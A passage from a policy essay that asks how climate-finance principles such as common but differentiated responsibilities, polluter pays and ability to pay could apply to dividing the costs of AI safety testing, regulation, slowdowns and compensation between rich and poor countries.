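None of them asks rich countries to compensate poor ones for harm from AI, the way small island states asked for compensation for rising seas in 1991. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, comes a little closer in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. The report recommends ways to hold governments as well as companies accountable, but accountability need not involve payment.

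### Could "AI for development" weaken safety rules?

Three researchers at the ILINA Program, an African research group, foresaw much of this debate in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023). They objected to the common assumption that only the United States, China and Europe can affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They argued that Southern countries matter because some may host the supercomputers or data centres on which companies train dangerous models, and some supply the workers whose ratings developers use to shape a model's behaviour. They added that programmers in countries such as India and Singapore could adapt a powerful, openly released model into something riskier.

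Abungu and colleagues' last reason is that developing countries have changed international rules by uniting behind a narrative. In one of their examples, climate change, many of these countries adopted the view that giving up fossil fuels would hold back their growth. India defended this view forcefully in Paris, and the Paris Agreement included CBDR and asked less of developing countries. Abungu and colleagues probably give India too much credit, because China and the United States had settled the wording of the principle a year earlier, and the agreement distinguished less sharply between developed and developing countries than Kyoto did.

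Medicines are a better example. A 1994 trade agreement required every member of the World Trade Organization to protect patents for at least 20 years. HIV was then spreading rapidly in South Africa and other poor countries, whose governments argued that public health mattered more than patents. The African Group asked for a special meeting, and in 2001 all members confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import drugs made under these licenses.

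Abungu and colleagues worried that developing countries would unite in the same way behind the idea that highly capable AI is essential for their development. They might then support weaker international safety rules and relax their own data protection and labour laws to attract AI companies, making it easier for someone to build and release a dangerous system. But strict drug patents mainly protected drug companies, so poor countries gained by loosening them, whereas safety rules for frontier AI would protect people in poor countries too.

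The first part of the prediction has come true. The South Centre now calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the South, and international lenders have encouraged this view. According to The Straits Times, the World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, internet access and skills. The International Monetary Fund was much more cautious, estimating that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year.

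There is less evidence that the development narrative has weakened safety rules. The G77 wants more than voluntary measures, the Global South Alliance wants red lines, and the strongest opposition to international rules has come from the United States. Host governments had also started to drop the word "safety" from the summits' names before India hosted one. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The New Delhi Declaration is weak on safety, but the United States might well not have signed a stronger text.

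The development narrative conflicts most clearly with safety in its support for open models. BRICS and the South Centre want open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, because it is cheap and frees countries from dependence on a single foreign supplier. But a developer cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and Abungu and colleagues named adapting open models as one route to catastrophe. They accepted that openness can also improve scrutiny and spread control, so they did not propose a ban.

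Instead, Abungu and colleagues suggested that anyone who adapts the most advanced models should have to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. Because Southern developers have less money, their assessments could be less demanding at first. This is CBDR applied to safety itself, although Abungu and colleagues did not call it that. Lighter assessments might be reasonable for models of modest ability, but they are hard to defend for a model that could do catastrophic harm, because the harm would be no smaller if the developer was poor.

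### Four kinds of Southern country

Abungu and colleagues treated the South as a group that might adopt a single narrative, but Cai and Guan doubt that its countries will act together on AI. They sort the countries into four types, based on each country's capacity (computing power, research, capital, skills and regulation) and what it wants from AI.

| Type | Main examples | What they want most |
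|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | AI that serves development goals |
| Rule-balancing | South-East Asian countries in ASEAN | Flexible regional rules that fit with foreign ones |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Their own technology and influence over the rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Outside help and ready-made rules |

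Countries differ greatly in their AI capacity. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6% of the American total. Fiji has no AI strategy yet and relies on foreign technology, while India has a large AI industry and the Emirates are using their oil wealth to become a regional centre for AI. A fund that gave each of them the same grant would make little sense. Cai and Guan expect Southern countries to cooperate only on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

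They recommend shared testing tools, international funding to build capacity, and rules that countries with few resources could phase in over time. The phase-in resembles the extra time developing countries got to comply with the ozone treaty. It suits rules on how governments and businesses use AI better than limits on frontier models, which a country like Fiji is unlikely to build soon.

Cai and Guan covered only about 22 of more than 150 countries and regions, and some of their rankings rest on estimates. They also left China out of their four types and discussed it alongside the United States and the European Union as one of the powers that write the rules. This is notable because both researchers are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government usually presents China as part of the Global South. If China helps write the rules, it is harder to explain why it should not also help pay for AI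 safety.

The same question applies to the Gulf states. Cai and Guan think the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would have to share computing power, open models and training with their neighbours to show that their AI plans serve the South as well as themselves. The Emirates made a small start at the New Delhi summit, where the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 agreed with an American company, Credo AI, to design systems for monitoring AI risks and to train governments and businesses across the Global South. This is a business deal rather than a duty, but it would mean that a Southern country was helping others to pay for AI safety. The Emirates have similarly pledged money to the loss and damage fund, although no treaty requires them to.

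## How far does the climate argument carry over to AI?

Some Southern countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, can afford AI safety, and China builds many of the systems that make it necessary. A rule that the North pays and the South receives would therefore fit AI even worse than it now fits climate change. But people can still ask who causes the risk, who gains from it and who can afford to deal with it.

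How far the climate argument carries over depends on which cost of AI safety is being shared. Research and testing resemble developing and installing cleaner technology. Limits on development and use are more like leaving coal in the ground, because companies lose income and users lose whatever the model would have done for them. Regulatory capacity in countries that import AI resembles adaptation, because it mainly protects the country that has it. Compensation for people harmed by AI resembles payment for loss and damage.

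### Dividing the bill

Suppose the world has four countries. A rich country and a middle-income country build frontier AI, while another rich country and a poor country import it. The table uses invented shares to show what each country would pay towards a bill of 100.

| | Rich developer | Middle-income developer | Rich importer | Poor importer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays (share of the risk created) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
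| Beneficiary pays (share of the gains from AI) | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Ability to pay | 50 | 15 | 34 | 1 |

As with the climate bill, the rules give similar results for the two extremes. The rich developer, most like the United States, pays at least half under every rule, and the poor importer pays almost nothing. The middle-income developer, most like China, pays twice as much under polluter pays as under ability to pay. A rich importer such as Qatar would much prefer polluter pays.

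The middle row counts gains from AI rather than from safety. If countries paid according to what they gained from safety, the poor importer would have to pay for protection against products that others made.

Countries are not always the right payers, however, so the next table applies the rules to each cost.

| Cost | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Its developer | Its developer and its users | Usually its developer |
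| General safety research | All frontier developers | Companies and countries that earn most from AI | Rich governments and companies |
| Limits on development and use | Developers bear their own losses | Developers and heavy users bear their own losses | Rich countries help poor users who lose out |
| Regulatory capacity in importing countries | Developers whose systems need checking | Companies that sell there, and partly the importer | Rich countries |
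| Compensation | The company that caused the harm | Companies that profited | Whoever can afford it |

The rules differ least on who should pay for testing, because the developer creates the risk, earns the income and can usually afford the tests. But the developer may pass the cost on to users. If testing a model cost $100 million and 500 million people used it, charging each user 20 cents more would cover the cost, and users in poor countries would pay part of it.

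Responsibility for regulatory capacity is harder to assign. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) scores countries on how they govern AI, and gives Northern countries an average of 55 and Southern countries 27. It found evidence that governments were putting their existing AI rules into practice in 66% of cases in the North and 45% in the South. Ability to pay is clearly a reason for Northern countries to help Southern ones with regulation. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the climate principle, including "respective capabilities", to argue for taking into account what poorer states are able to do.

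The polluter-pays argument is weaker for imported AI, because importers usually choose to buy it, whereas nobody in Chad chose to receive CO2 from Detroit. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic tool would normally expect to pay for checking it, as it does with medicines. But a country can also suffer a cyberattack carried out with a model it never bought, and then it has made no choice that would justify making it pay for protection.

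A government could charge AI companies an inspection fee. But UNCTAD points out that small countries may lack the institutions and economic strength to regulate large technology companies, which have less need to cooperate with them than with big markets. A company might stop selling in a country that charged too much.

The natural rule for compensation is that the polluter pays, and AI harm is sometimes easier to trace than climate damage. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives the example of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because their developers trained them on data from rich countries (*Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*). A court could identify the product and the company that made it. But a local firm may have adapted the system, and a hospital may have misused it. Oweke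 complains that governments have no shared rules for deciding who is responsible when such harm crosses a border.

Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

### Few producers, many people exposed

Frontier AI has even fewer producers than CO2. A few countries, mainly the United States and China, control most advanced AI development. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much in AI as they do in greenhouse gas emissions. In late 2024, Nvidia alone had 90% of the market for the graphics processors used in large-scale AI, according to UNCTAD.

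The possible harm from AI, however, is worldwide. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares AI to climate change because both pose global and possibly irreversible risks. The gains are unequal too, and countries that gain little still face the danger. The United Nations has also compared the two problems. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* quotes the UN as saying that the costs of addressing climate change "do not fall evenly" and that poorer countries need international help.

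Some of AI's harm is also climate harm. Trisha Ray, a researcher at an Indian think tank, proposed reviving common but differentiated responsibilities for the emissions from AI's data centres. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray 2022) summarises it. The proposal doesn't need an analogy between AI and climate, since a tonne of CO2 from a data centre warms the planet as much as a tonne from a steel mill, but it has little to do with whether the models are safe.

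### What has no counterpart

| | Climate change | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Past harm | A measured stock of CO2 | Separate incidents with no common unit |
| Largest risks | Build up over decades | May arrive within years |
| Main actors | States negotiate over emissions from their territory | A few companies build the riskiest systems |
| Knowledge | Spread slowly before 1990 | Many developers know of the risk as they build |
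| China | Outside Annex I | A leading developer |

CO2 emitted in 1950 still warms the planet, but a chatbot that its developer withdrew in 2023 no longer endangers anyone. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because copies remain in use even if the developer regrets the release. Researchers could add up the computing power each country has used to train AI, but the total would not measure the risk that country created, because a careful developer might also use a lot of computing power. AI also has no counterpart to the carbon budget, so nobody can calculate a country's equal share or how far the country has exceeded it.

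Without a stock of past harm, there is little evidence of a debt and no basis for calculating its size. AI companies have already harmed people, including misdiagnosed patients, but each company owes redress for the specific injuries it caused. It would be hard to turn these separate claims into a sum that the North as a whole owes the South.

The polluter-pays principle can still apply to future risks. Governments make drivers buy insurance before they have harmed anyone. Similarly, a frontier developer could owe money for tests and precautions because of what it is building now. A developer's current work is a better basis for sharing most AI safety costs than an appeal to history.

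The argument against AI developers is stronger because the risk is already known. Stern excused early emitters as "blissfully ignorant", but governments acknowledged at Bletchley in 2023 that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a significant portion of developers apparently believe there is a real risk that their work threatens humanity's existence.

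A company might reply, as Posner and Sunstein did about early emissions, that an activity is not negligent until scientists agree that it is dangerous. Scientists disagree about the dangers of AI. Perlo contrasts Bengio, who considers AI a possible threat to human existence, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such claims "complete B.S." But this defence would sound odd from a company whose head had warned the Security Council about AI.

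The main actors in AI are companies. UNCTAD reports that companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while American government agencies other than the defence department spent $1.5 billion. Two objections to climate debt are therefore also much weaker when applied to AI. The people who made the decisions are mostly alive, and a court can fine a company without charging taxpayers who opposed what it did.

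Governments still matter, because a company's own government usually has the most power to make it pay for precautions. Just Security describes most states as wary of regulating AI too aggressively, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. The International Court of Justice has applied the duty to prevent harm abroad to emissions. No court has extended that duty to frontier AI, but if one did, it would fall most heavily on the United States and China.

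China could therefore not expect the kind of exemption it had under Kyoto. Americans still resented that exemption in 2023, when, according to Perlo, the House of Representatives voted unanimously that China was not a developing country. China's role in climate politics has also changed. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that the country once refused binding targets but now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. A list of AI powers drawn up today might look as dated in fifteen years as Annex I does now.

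### When safety belongs to everyone

Economists call something a public good if nobody can easily be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is one example. Some researchers and officials describe AI safety as a global public good, since a method for keeping models under control could protect people everywhere. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that this description helps to explain why companies spend too little on safety. A company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, as a country does when it cuts emissions in the four-country game.

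However, Blomquist and colleagues warn that the description could dilute responsibility. People now mostly expect leading developers and their governments to make AI safe, and there is a clear moral argument for this. If safety becomes a common project of all countries, those developers could more easily present themselves as one contributor among many. Similarly, Country A in the four-country game was much better off when all four split the past damage equally than when each paid for what it had caused.

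Blomquist and colleagues connect this to complaints that climate treaties can make all countries equally responsible for a problem that some countries did more to cause. They also think AI safety rules could make developing countries fear for their economic growth, as emission limits did.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a public good could let developers avoid a duty, but they do not show that this has already happened. Their warning also does not mean people should drop the term, which describes who benefits from safety and leaves open who should provide it. Clean air is a public good too, but governments still make factories pay for filters.

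Charging developers the full cost of AI safety could backfire, though. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies may do less safety research if they have to pay for it and then share the results with competitors. Some of the research also makes models more capable, so governments may not want to share it with rivals. Public money might therefore be better spent on general research, while each company pays to test its own models.

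### The weakest place

There is a good reason to want every country involved. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) argues that a gap in any one country's rules could endanger the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about "weakest link" problems, and mention that developers might move to places with lighter rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge worked on both papers, co-leading the first and co-writing the second.

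Open models make the problem worse, because anyone who downloads their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can run them without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, a comparable open one might appear about four months later, so strict rules for closed models alone would contain the ability for about that long. This is a rough guide, because the lag in a particular dangerous ability may differ from the lag in general ability.

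A Kyoto-style exemption would be riskier for AI than it was for climate. Each tonne of CO2 from an exempt country adds a little to warming, but one exempt developer could cause a catastrophe by itself. This is a strong argument for applying the same safety rules to everyone who can build a model that could do this. However, very few countries have companies that can build one, and the poorest countries would gain little if they were exempted from rules on training frontier models.

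The weakest-link argument also gives no reason to charge every country equally. Suppose three countries have safety levels of 9, 9 and 2, and the world is only as safe as the lowest. Raising either of the higher levels would achieve nothing, while raising the lowest by 1 costs 4 and is worth 3 to each country. The third country would lose 1 by paying alone, but if one of the others paid half, each of the two would gain 1. So a rich country may have a selfish reason to pay for a poor country's regulator, at least where that country hosts data centres or companies that adapt powerful models.

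The World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, also recommends differentiated responsibility for AI, modelled on CBDR. Chinese companies would have heavy duties if responsibility were assigned by capability, but China might claim light ones if it were assigned by development status.

### Duties by country or by activity

Governments can avoid arguing about who counts as a developing country by attaching duties to what a developer does. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

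training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has to meet the extra duties if it offers the model in the EU. The same rule applies to developers in Paris, Hangzhou and San Francisco.

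The ozone treaty also used activity to decide who had lighter duties, since only developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals could comply late. A rule based on model size covers a company as soon as its models are large enough, whereas a country can be added to Annex I only with its government's consent.

The choice of threshold still determines who bears the burden. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²¹, a treaty would cover a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which many universities could build. A threshold that low would burden newcomers in India or Brazil as well as the largest companies.

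Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Some researchers want officials to revise the threshold every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold and could order developers to pause. When they proposed it, nearly all the countries with such institutes were rich, so poorer countries would have had little say in those decisions.

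A threshold works well for assigning the cost of testing and limits, but paying for an inspector in Nairobi requires a separate rule. Countries still differ greatly in their ability to pay.

### Who would pay for a slowdown?

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate globally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Neither settled who should bear the resulting losses.

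Companies and their investors would bear the most obvious costs, because they would earn less from models they released later. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, but each would lose much less if they all slowed down together. The leading companies might even gain if the same limits stopped newer ones from catching up. Under the polluter-pays principle, the companies would have no better claim to compensation than the oil exporters who asked for it at Kyoto.

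People in poor countries could lose too. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa. If a slowdown delayed those gains by a year, income there would be about 0.4% lower in each of ten years, or 4% of one year's income in total. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because hospitals and schools could keep adopting existing models while companies delayed new ones. For many hospitals and schools, a lack of electricity, internet access and skills is also a bigger obstacle than a lack of better models.

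The level of the limit matters more for countries that want to build their own AI. Harvard International Review reports a fear that limits on development would keep less-developed countries from catching up. A limit set above today's best models would leave them room to do so, but a lower one would stop newcomers while the leaders kept the models they already had. An emissions cap based on current emissions would similarly favour the largest emitters.

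If a slowdown worked, poor countries would also benefit from the reduced risk, possibly while giving up little themselves. The rules differ mainly in how they treat users who lose something they need, such as a better diagnostic tool. The ability-to-pay rule would support giving these users cheap access to safe existing models, which the companies calling for a slowdown could provide.

### Borrowing climate institutions

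UNCTAD proposes an AI centre modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help, information and policy advice through a network of experts. This is a sensible way to provide regulatory capacity, because a small country could use specialists it cannot afford to employ. UNCTAD counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of seven major AI governance initiatives, so many governments have few other sources of help. But UNCTAD wants the centre mainly to help countries adopt and develop AI. The centre would need a separate budget for testing, because it could otherwise easily neglect advice on checking AI systems in favour of advice on buying them.

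Other writers want an AI version of the Paris Agreement. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, independent testing and duties for companies. Countries would strengthen their commitments over time, as they are supposed to under the Paris Agreement. She also borrows inspection and limits from nuclear treaties, because she thinks countries don't trust each other enough to rely on promises.

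She is right to add them. Under Paris a country can set a weak target or miss a strong one, and the world warms somewhat more. With frontier AI, a single broken promise could lead to disaster. Perlo also points out that the climate talks took 21 yearly conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) credits climate governance with keeping attention on the problem but not with meaningfully reducing emissions. Palacio wants developing countries to have a voice in her agreement but does not propose how to share its costs.

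The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power that frontier models need. Companies could reduce their costs by investing in safety, and random audits with rising penalties would discourage cheating. If governments distributed the permits in proportion to population, India would receive about 18% of them and could sell most to American and Chinese companies, much as Agarwal and Narain wanted it to sell unused emission quotas. But a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it, while two training runs of equal size may carry very different risks. The permits would therefore have to supplement safety tests.

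A compensation fund would be the hardest to copy. The climate loss and damage fund relies on voluntary pledges, but an AI fund could instead copy the two layers of the oil-spill treaties, with the responsible company paying up to a limit and a shared pool paying beyond it. If the limit were $10 billion and a company's AI system caused $25 billion of damage, the pool would pay $15 billion. Frontier developers could pay into the pool before any harm occurred, in proportion to their training compute above a threshold.

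Victims would still need to show that AI had caused their losses, but not that a particular country owed them a historical debt. The pool could help after a cyberattack on hospitals or a series of wrong diagnoses, but could not cover a catastrophe that also ruined the companies and governments paying into it.
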